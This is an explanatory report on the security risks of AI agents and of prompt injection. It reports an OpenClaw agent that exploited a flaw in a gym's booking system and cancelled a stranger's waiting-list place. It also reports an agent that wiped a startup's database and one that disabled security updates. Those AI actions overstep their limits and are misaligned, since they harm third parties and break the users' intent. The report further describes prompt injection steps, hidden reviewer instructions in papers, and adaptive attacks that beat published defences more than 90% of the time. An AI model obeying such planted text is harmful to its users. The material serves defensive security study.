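# Security Risks and Benefits of Deployed AI Systems, as Security Researchers Assess Them

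## What a deployed AI system is and who assesses its security

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, data sources, tools and permissions around it. Examples include a chatbot on a company's website and a program that reads a manager's email and drafts replies. Security researchers study what an attacker, an error or a careless design could make such a system do, and whether the system is useful enough to justify the risk. Much of the answer depends on what the owner has connected to the model.

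### From a model to an agent

The model itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Text goes in, each layer transforms it in turn, and text comes out. Developers set the weights in stages, as the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla explains in the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). In pre-training, they adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next word well. For example, the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples then turns this predictor into something usable, such as a chatbot that answers most questions and refuses some.

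In the simplest deployment, a user types into a chat window, the provider's computers run the model, and a response comes back. The response may be false or offensive, but it affects the world only through the person who reads it. The system also has no information about events after its training.

Developers get around that limit by adding other text to the model's input. They may attach particular documents, or have the system search for relevant ones each time a user asks something, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the answers more current, but part of the model's input now comes from whoever wrote the web page or file rather than from the user.

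An agent can also act. An ordinary program, called the agent wrapper, sits between the user and the model and runs tools that read a calendar, send email and search the web. In Rescorla's example, a user asks an agent to book a meeting with Alice and Bob.

1. The wrapper sends the request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model outputs a specially structured piece of text that names a tool, `check_availability`.
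3. The wrapper recognises the structure, runs the tool and sends the result (the hours when Alice and Bob are free) back to the model. The user gets no notice of this exchange.
4. The model's next output names a second tool, `make_invitation`, and the wrapper creates the meeting in a suitable slot.
5. The model outputs an ordinary sentence saying that the meeting is booked, and the wrapper passes it on to the user.

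The model only produces text, and the wrapper turns some of that text into actions, such as changes to a calendar. A fault that would make a chatbot write a wrong sentence can therefore make an agent send a wrong invitation or delete a file. Rescorla regards these as essentially the same problem of incorrect output, except that the agent's output goes to a tool instead of a reader.

Developers can easily make an agent more capable by adding tools, because each tool comes with its own description and the model need not be retrained. A tool may do as little as query a web service or as much as run any command on the user's computer with the user's own rights. Its access depends on the permissions people grant it, and they often grant too many. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber security agencies from the United States,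 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. Many agents also have a memory that lasts between tasks, a planning routine, and sometimes the ability to start sub-agents for parts of the work.

Products that look different may share a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Much of the difference between agents therefore lies in their wrappers, tools and permissions. Outsiders have little information for judging these. Only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations, and the compilers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

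### Hosted and open-weight models

Whoever builds such a system must also choose where the model runs. In a hosted deployment, the provider keeps the weights secret and runs the model on machines it controls, and customers use it through a chat window or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Rescorla cites figures of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for initial training, but running a finished model costs far less, and the smallest models fit on a laptop. He says the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight models, have historically been six months to a year behind the leading closed models, though some recent releases are competitive on some tasks.

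Hosted and open-weight models each have security benefits and risks. The provider of a hosted model can filter requests and responses and watch for abuse, but its customers must send it their data and cannot see what it does with the data. The provider can also change the model's behaviour at any time, even for one particular user. A hospital that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre keeps patients' records away from the model's developer and can test a copy that the developer cannot change. However, malicious users can also run an open-weight model without filters and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is public.

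A customer who runs a model locally still cannot be sure whether to trust it. The weights are numbers, and inspecting them does not show whether the developer trained the model to misbehave in hidden ways.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and threat models

Researchers describe all this in terms that predate current AI. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a *vulnerability* as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The cause may be a programming error, a configuration choice or an unexpected interaction between two systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of the term. The most common describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and the word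 "trigger" means that they cover accidents too.

The mention of a policy matters too. If the meeting agent's owner never decided whether Bob may learn about Alice's other appointments, people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent that tells him has a vulnerability or is working as designed.

CERT/CC defines an *exploit* as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be only to prove that the flaw exists. For language models, the definition has to be slightly broader, because a few sentences of plain English in an email can have the same effect as a program. An *incident* is an actual or attempted violation of a security policy, and a product can have a vulnerability for years without an incident.

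CERT/CC also separates a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, since some flaws matter only in certain configurations. The distinction suits AI systems well because the same model may be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous in software that lets it pay invoices.

A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. For the meeting agent, the attacker might be an outsider who has no account but can send the user an invitation, and who wants to learn who else the user is meeting. If the attacker is instead a colleague who can already edit the shared calendar, different defences matter.

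NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The meeting agent's attack surface includes the text of incoming invitations, calendar entries written by other people, the descriptions of its tools and the connection to the model provider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that every added component widens the attack surface. Web search, for instance, brings strangers' text into the model's input, which the model can treat as an instruction (prompt injection).

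### The parties and what each could do

Rescorla counts five kinds of participant in an AI system. Any of them may have reason to distrust the others, and misbehaviour by any one can make the whole system misbehave. AI systems therefore fit badly into the division between owner and attackers that conventional threat models often use.

| Participant | Part in the system | What it could do if hostile |
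|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies the model and usually runs it | Misuse customers' data, or return false or dangerous results |
| Training-data sources | Publish the web pages and other material that the provider trains on | Plant material that degrades the model or gives it dangerous behaviour |
| Model customers | Use the model | Get it to produce what the provider forbids, such as sexual images of children or help with bioweapons |
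| Outside data | Reaches the model through the user, as emails or documents | Carry text that makes an email agent send the user's messages to a stranger |
| Outside systems | Answer the agent's searches and tool calls | Return wrong results, or text that exploits weaknesses in the model |

The provider and the customer could each attack the other, so a claim that a system is "secure" means little unless we know whom it is secure against and for whose benefit. An assessment may also leave out the person with the most to lose. Rescorla describes software that records a medical visit and writes a transcript into the patient's health record. It involves at least five parties: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model provider and the company that runs the record system. The transcription company can keep the recording from the model provider by running its model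 locally, but it still receives the recording itself, and the patient neither chose that company nor deals with it.

### Why a model is harder to predict than a program

Large distributed systems had participants with conflicting interests long before AI. According to Rescorla, language models add behaviour that even their designers cannot predict. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, and although their mistakes cause vulnerabilities, the program largely follows those rules in normal use. Developers instead train a model towards certain behaviour, which gives no firm assurance about how it will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. Many models also respond differently when a user enters the same prompt twice. A system that passed every test may therefore still misbehave in use.

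The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science, call this a lack of behavioural guarantees in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The report says that users have to think about a model's outputs in terms of probabilities, and that even experts cannot always predict or explain those outputs.

Measurements of agents support this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares how agents behave over repeated runs of the same tasks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. The meeting agent, for example, might check Alice's calendar before inviting her in one run and after inviting her in another. Newer models were moderately more reliable on the τ-bench benchmark and barely more reliable on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, though generally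 more robust. The study dates from February 2026 and doesn't cover models released since, but its results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is more reliable.

A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a hundred thousand requests is a nuisance to them, but it becomes more serious when an attacker can search for the input that causes it and then use that input every time. Researchers often call misbehaviour without an attacker a *safety* problem and misbehaviour that an attacker provokes a *security* problem. Rescorla concedes that the border between them is blurred. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and users learn to push back ("I will get fired if you don't help"), a tactic that someone with worse intentions would also use.

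Assessors differ in how much they emphasise what sets AI apart from other software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI within their existing cyber security frameworks because they consider AI systems fundamentally IT systems, though they also find agents harder to secure than traditional systems. Both views can hold because the parts of an AI system differ. The wrapper, tools and permissions are ordinary software to which established security methods apply, but those methods do not offer comparable assurance for the model.

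### Who security researchers are and what they produce

Security researchers need no particular licence or employer. The person who finds a flaw is often working independently, according to CERT/CC. Others work in universities, companies and government agencies. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* lists the wish to protect people among the usual motives, along with curiosity, which is typical of hobbyists. Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England of Datica Research and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote the National Academies report. Their advisers included, among others, a Google researcher and the chief of Texas Cyber Command.

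Their work takes several forms, which support different kinds of claims. The most concrete is the attack demonstration, often with "proof of concept" code that lets others repeat the attack. This shows that an attack works on a particular system, but not how often anyone uses it. Tests such as the reliability measurements above produce rates that apply to the tasks and models tested.

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, combined a survey of people's judgements with a literature review and an analysis of benchmarks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected judgements more formally through a Delphi study, in which 272 AI experts, by no means all of them security specialists, rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave their reasons anonymously, saw one another's reasons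 and could revise their ratings. Saeri and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities summarise what the panel believed and are not measured frequencies.

In an expert consultation, such as the National Academies report, a few specialists weigh published evidence and outside advice to inform decision makers. That report makes no formal recommendations. Official guidance does include recommendations, such as the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on what organisations should do about agents now, before the research is complete.

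### Attack, defence and target

The National Academies report divides its subject by the three roles AI can play in security. Attackers can use it, as when a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software. Defenders can use it too, as when the bank uses a model to find the flaw first. AI can also be the target, as when an attacker goes after the bank's own AI system. The report expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the near term. Treating AI as a target raises the separate question of how much access a system should have when its model may misbehave.

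The report stresses that these roles overlap. Suppose a company has an agent read its network logs and block suspicious connections. The agent is a tool of defence, but it also becomes a target if an intruder who can write to those logs adds an entry that leads it to block the company's own staff. The intruder may use another model to compose that entry. If the company lets the agent block more connections without asking anyone, the agent can stop real intruders faster, but a false entry can do more damage.

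## What it means to use an AI system securely

The company could judge whether it is using its log-reading agent securely by checking who can read and change its data, how well the model resists false log entries, or how much damage the agent could do if it acted on a false entry. Each check reflects a different definition of security, and an agent can pass one and fail another.

### Three definitions

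The classical definition of security rests on three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can use it when they need it. Losing any of them is a security failure, whatever the cause. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, all three fail, and no single bug explains it. Several agents share a task, and a small flaw makes them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources, so availability fails. Integrity fails when some agents produce false results and others accept them as true. Finally, confidentiality fails when one agent picks a malicious tool that exposes sensitive documents.

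The classical definition works less well for judging an agent's individual actions, because it depends on permission and an agent usually acts with its user's permissions. If a stranger's email tricks the agent into forwarding the user's messages, the mail server's log shows an authorised account sending mail, with no sign of a breach.

Researchers who study models often define security differently, calling a system secure if attackers cannot make its model misbehave. They measure this by the share of attacks that succeed. If each attempt independently works with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and providers may close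 an account after repeated suspicious requests. But a low success rate is still less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. The rate also doesn't measure the consequences of a successful attack, which may be an offensive sentence in a chat window or a payment to a criminal.

Another definition, which allows for the model to fail, is that use is secure if the harm an attacker or a misbehaving model can cause stays within limits the user has accepted. Limiting what the system can do, so that misbehaviour causes little damage, is called containment. To apply the definition, the owner considers every sequence of actions that the software around the model would carry out on request and identifies the most harmful one. Sequences matter because two harmless actions can be harmful together. For example, an agent that reads a private file and then sends an email may have leaked the file.

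Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to ten invoices a day, each for at most $200. If an accountant reviews the payments every five working days, the company can lose at most $10,000 before someone notices. That limit holds even if an attacker controls the model's entire output, provided that ordinary software enforces the caps and the model cannot change them. It doesn't cover other harms, such as a leak of the suppliers' bank details. Still, the company can calculate it without predicting the model's behaviour, which makes this definition the most practical of the three for agents.

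### Secure against whom, and at what risk

On any of these definitions, whether an AI system is used securely depends on the threat model. Apple and Meta, for example, run some AI models on hardware that can prove to a remote user which software it is running. Rescorla explains that the main purpose is to assure users that the system will not leak their data. The proof does not show that the model's answers are correct. Most commercial systems of this kind also cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the machines. The same service may therefore protect a patient's messages from a remote intruder but not from someone inside the data centre, and it may give the patient bad medical advice in either case.

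People can change their threat model without noticing. Banks often email customers only to say that a statement is ready, and make them log in to read it, so the email provider never receives the statement. A customer who asks an AI agent for help with their finances gives the agent the information that this arrangement kept private. Courts can also order AI companies to disclose users' chats, a risk that a user worried only about hackers would miss. Rescorla notes that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*.

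The accepted level of risk matters just as much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to fit agents to the level of risk they already tolerate, and to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. A shop and a hospital could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same scheduling agent, because a lost appointment loses the shop a sale but may seriously harm a patient. It also matters who accepts the risk, because the harm may fall on someone else.

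### Safety, security and the missing attacker

Whether a problem is one of safety or security depends on whether there is an attacker. This distinction is hard to apply to a case that ABC News in Australia reported in August 2026. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes a man who asked OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's limit on advance bookings. The man, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether it could also move him up. The agent discovered that the booking software's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, did not properly check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the list, then told the man that he was now third. He asked it to put the other person back, but it could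 not.

The evidence is thin because the published accounts rest on the man's own story and his messages with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical, and he later took down his blog post and declined a BBC interview. The AI Incident Database's page under his name, *Andrew Bird*, dates the event to 30 April 2026 and lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6, but it too uses the word "reportedly". The story is still technically plausible, since a missing check of this kind would let anyone cancel anyone's booking. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that he had used similar examples as hypotheticals in his talks. The case is a good test of the definitions even if some details are wrong.

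Whether there is an adversary depends partly on whose system we are assessing. The user wanted a gym class and saw no attack, since no outsider had tampered with his agent. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," he wrote, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*. For the gym, it was an intrusion, because an outside program exploited a flaw to alter another customer's record. The software company has to fix the missing check whether the next program to find it is helpful or hostile.

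The three definitions also lead to different conclusions about this case. The gym's system was insecure in the classical sense because the integrity of the waiting list failed. The case did not test the model's resistance to attack, because nobody attacked the model. Under the bounded-damage definition, the user may have been willing to risk a wrong booking of his own, but the person who lost a place had accepted no risk. A user's limits therefore have to cover harm to other people, or an agent could count as secure while harming anyone but its owner.

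A user's intent can also be impossible to determine from a request. Rescorla gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for something its designers meant to forbid, without knowing about the prohibition. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which would have helped investigators, because its permissions allow this even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. A well-meaning employee who thought the logs were clutter could type the same request. The agent would have no way to tell the two apart, and the company would lose the logs either way. Holding every request to delete logs until an authorised person approves it deals with both cases.

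In a third case, the adversary is obvious, but containment does not help. In 2025 a researcher named Lin found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site, where scientists post work before formal review, including one for any AI system reading the paper to give only a positive review. Rescorla, who recounts the finding, says it is unclear how well these instructions worked, though other experiments suggest the method can work. Strict permissions can stop an agent from opening a forbidden file or emailing the paper to a stranger, but they cannot stop a model that obeys the instructions from writing a false review, because the user asked for a review.

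People can still limit the harm, but only by changing how they use the output. An editor who reads the paper and treats the AI review as one opinion among several suffers less harm than an editor who accepts or rejects papers based on the review's score.

The distinction between safety and security still helps in estimating how often something will go wrong, because an attacker can repeat a rare failure at will. It is less useful for choosing controls, as the firewall example shows, and the agencies recommend analysing both kinds of problem together. One method they suggest is System Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers developed for complex systems. The analyst starts with the losses the owner cannot accept, works out which actions by the system would lead to them, and looks for anything that could cause those actions, including mistakes and attacks.

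### The case for assuming the worst

Rescorla recommends going further when the system is an agent. He argues that its owner should treat the model as "maximally malicious", as if it would do the worst thing its position allows. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fully harden current models against malicious input.
2. Nobody can ensure that users give instructions clear enough to rule out harmful results.
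3. The capabilities given to the agent are therefore the main limit on the damage.
4. So the owner should judge a deployment by the worst that those capabilities permit.

The assumption covers a dishonest provider, an honest model that makes a mistake, and an outsider who takes control of the model through a planted instruction. The owner can make it without knowing which of these they will face or believing that the model has bad intentions.

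The claim that models cannot be fully hardened has good support. Rescorla cites research in which rewriting a forbidden request as a poem was enough to jailbreak a variety of models, making them produce what their providers had trained them to refuse. He also reports that no robust defence against prompt injection exists and that one may be infeasible with current designs. But incomplete hardening can still be useful. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to do what the gym agent did. If an owner knew that a model failed only once in ten million requests, even under attack, it would be excessive to treat the model as if it were always malicious.

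Owners seldom know how often their AI systems will fail. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, current methods of evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. When the probability of a failure is unknown, it makes sense to limit the damage it could do.

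Any list of prohibitions a user gives an agent will omit something. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether the man should have told his agent to book a class without hacking anything or removing anyone from a waiting list. Few people would think to say that. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Rescorla points out that programmers and lawyers struggle to write exact instructions even in languages meant for precision.

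It is fair to object that the fault lies less in the wording than in the model, which should have supplied the missing limits or asked. A human assistant sent to book a class knows without being told not to cancel a stranger's place. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the gym case was a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the agent's behaviour did not match what its user intended. But the objection weakens the argument only if models come to supply those limits dependably, and until then the owner has the same problem. The owner also cannot simply forbid every step that the instructions leave out, because people use agents so that they need not spell out each step. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that agents may "go rogue" when they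 take actions not explicitly in their instructions, but an agent that checks Alice's calendar before inviting her to a meeting also takes such an action.

The claim that capabilities set the main limit on damage needs the most qualification. Backups, spending caps and human approval also reduce harm, so the claim holds only if "capabilities" includes every control that the model cannot override. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. A person watching a screen could hardly have stopped it in time, but a required approval or an access limit could have, because each applies before the deletion.

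The controls are also software and can have flaws. In *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), WASOC, the Western Australian government's security operations centre, listed six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The centre warned that an attacker could hijack a developer's agent without any action by the user, although it had no reports of exploitation on the state government's networks. Owners who count only the permissions on their own side may also underestimate what an agent can do on the open internet. In the gym case, the user had never given his agent permission to cancel other people's bookings, but it could do so because someone else's system lacked a check.

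### What the assumption costs

The most serious objection to assuming that an AI system is malicious is that this removes most of an agent's usefulness. Nobody would give a malicious assistant their email, their credit card or permission to change files, and an agent without any of these can do little more than a chatbot. Applied consistently, the assumption would even rule out asking a chatbot about a medical symptom, since a malicious model could lie. Businesses accept that some employees will steal or make expensive mistakes, but they keep some checks in place and give people the access they need to work.

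Rescorla accepts much of this. He writes that agents become both more useful and more dangerous as they gain capabilities, so any use involves a trade-off. He doesn't measure the trade-off, and there is no measurement behind the objection's "most" either. How much value an agent loses when its capabilities are restricted surely varies by task. An agent that drafts replies for its user to send keeps much of its value if it can't send them itself, but an agent meant to answer customers at night loses nearly all of its value.

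The worst-case assumption is easier to defend as a way to calculate exposure than as a rule for refusing access. The company with the invoice agent can assume malice, calculate an exposure of $10,000, and decide that the saved labour is worth the risk. If it raises the cap to $20,000 per invoice, the exposure becomes $1 million, and it may decide otherwise. The comparison with employees also has limits, because an employee can be dismissed or sued, and because a weakness in a widely used model can appear in thousands of companies on the same day, which one employee's bad judgement does not usually do.

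The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a more permissive approach, in which an agent starts with little autonomy and gains more as evaluations go well. This seems reasonable but is hard to reconcile with the assumption of malice. Months of good behaviour are evidence that an agent seldom makes mistakes on its usual work, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a planted instruction it has not yet encountered. A model built to misbehave later would also behave well during a trial. A good record can justify fewer checks for routine errors, but it is a poor reason to remove the limits on what an attacker could do.

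### What six agencies advised, and what organisations do

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which stops well short of advising a ban on agents. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it is the first guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the agencies' five countries, and contains more than 100 recommendations. These address risks in five areas: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

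The agencies' central advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it. They should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, though the agencies set no date or test for that.

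The agencies advise treating AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. OpenClaw's flaws support that advice, because administrators can fix them in the usual way, by installing a corrected version. A company that left its agents out of its routine updates might not learn that they needed one.

The term "low-risk" is the weak point in the advice. Booking a gym class seems low-risk and non-sensitive, yet it allegedly ended with a stranger losing a place. The task itself was harmless, but the agent could reach a system that other people depended on. In its response to the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks and added that a person should review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they involve other companies' services or other users. That rule is more useful here because the agent would have had to ask before cancelling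 anything. The directorate also advised online service providers to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

Actual use only partly matches this advice. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work, which is hard to reconcile with a limit to low-risk tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, last modified in September) opens with the same observation. Common products don't fit the advice easily either because, as Rescorla notes, agents need privileged access to be effective, for example to passwords, credit cards or the files on a computer.

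In *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward*, the head of the payments company Netevia says it keeps agents in internal processes because it cannot take chances with people's money. Other companies have moved faster. In ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?*, Xavier Sheikrojan of the fraud-prevention company Signifyd says that PayPal and Amazon already enable purchases by agents, and that retailers often cannot see clearly how those purchases came about.

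Broader figures are weaker evidence. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, reports a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications will include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. This is a forecast, and it does not show what those agents will be allowed to do. An organisation can only limit the access of agents it knows about, and Mills also cites research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which most organisations had already found agents they did not know they had.

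US agencies have since addressed how to respond when the limits fail. In October 2026, NIST and two of the guidance's American co-authors, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. The practices are voluntary, as Townsend notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

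## Instructions hidden in the data a model reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where an AI system will read it as data, and the model follows the text as an instruction. The text may be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a file. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or a bug in its software. How strictly an owner should limit an agent therefore depends partly on how well its model resists such text.

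### How the attack works

Suppose the user of the meeting agent asks for a summary of today's invitations, and one of them comes from an attacker.

1. The developer has written standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt. The wrapper adds the user's request after them.
2. The model outputs a call to the tool that reads invitations. The wrapper runs the tool and adds the results, including the attacker's invitation, to the same text.
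3. Software converts the whole text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers.
4. The model calculates a likely next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The attacker's words enter this calculation in the same way as the user's.
5. If those words have steered the output towards a harmful tool call, such as one that forwards the user's messages, the wrapper runs it with the user's permissions.

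Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's request begins, and a wrapper can put its own delimiters around an email or a web page. These markers help because developers train models to give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and other text can outweigh the model's learned tendency to respond to them.

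An attack may succeed even against a model that gives the user's task full priority. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common technique that presents the harmful action as a step the task requires, so the model may carry it out to finish the task.

In prompt injection, an outsider works against the user's intentions, and the user may lose private data or files. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues define it, users themselves work against the intentions of the model's designer, usually to obtain material that could harm the public. A provider can close the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but a prompt injection arrives through the victim's account. Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects also helps little when the attacker wants it to forward an email, a task users request every day.

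### Why it differs from SQL injection

For decades, security engineers have dealt with data that computers treat as commands. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL can read or change the database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database engine then never interprets that text as a command.

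David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one contains hidden text asking the model to approve it. The attack resembles SQL injection, but a database has separate operations for executing commands and storing data, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour instructions, or highlighting the data, adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

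He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker manipulates into using privileges the attacker does not have. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the manipulation less likely and less harmful. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

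This leads him to favour ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while the meeting agent read a stranger's invitation, it could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not forward the user's mail. David C is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

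His worry is based partly on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

### Can developers make a model immune?

Some argue that models cannot separate instructions from data because both arrive in a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the design of current models enforces a boundary between them. The best reply is that designs can change. David C mentions a feature of ARM processors that labels memory by purpose and enforces the labels, and a future model could perhaps attach a similar label to every token. But the labels would guarantee little unless something also forced the model's calculation to respect them.

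If a model separates instructions from data only through a learned tendency, it will probably fail on some inputs, because training covers a finite number of examples and attackers can write anything. Such failures may be acceptable if they are rare enough, since people also learn to tell an order they should obey from a letter they should file, and they sometimes get it wrong.

Attackers, however, can search for the rare inputs that work. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because a single success can be enough to steal private data. But searching takes many attempts and some feedback, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. These obstacles protect a company with an unusual internal agent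 better than they protect users of a popular product, because an attacker can buy the popular product, test attacks on it in private, and then send the email that works to many users.

Separating data from instructions perfectly would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. For example, programmers have coding agents set up software by following the installation steps in its README file. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers added a malicious step to 500 such files. The agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the documents, and none identified the malicious instructions. The researchers recommend treating outside documents as partly trusted and checking requested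 actions more carefully the more sensitive they are. The problem then becomes deciding which actions to allow rather than recognising instructions.

The argument gives good reason to think that nobody can guarantee a current model's immunity, and that more training of the same kind will not change this. It does not show that successful attacks must remain common. Companies with a commercial interest in announcing a solution have been cautious too. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

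### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using a method suited to each. Developers had published many defences that appeared to work almost perfectly, but the team suspected that the tests were too easy. Most tests used a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack not adjusted to the defence.

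Every method followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the most promising to write the next set. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts after seeing the target's responses. In another, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for better scores. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

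Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling workplace messages and booking travel while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that work by changing how the prompt is arranged. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

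| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the input with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
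| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. That figure was accurate, but it gave little indication of how often new attacks would succeed.

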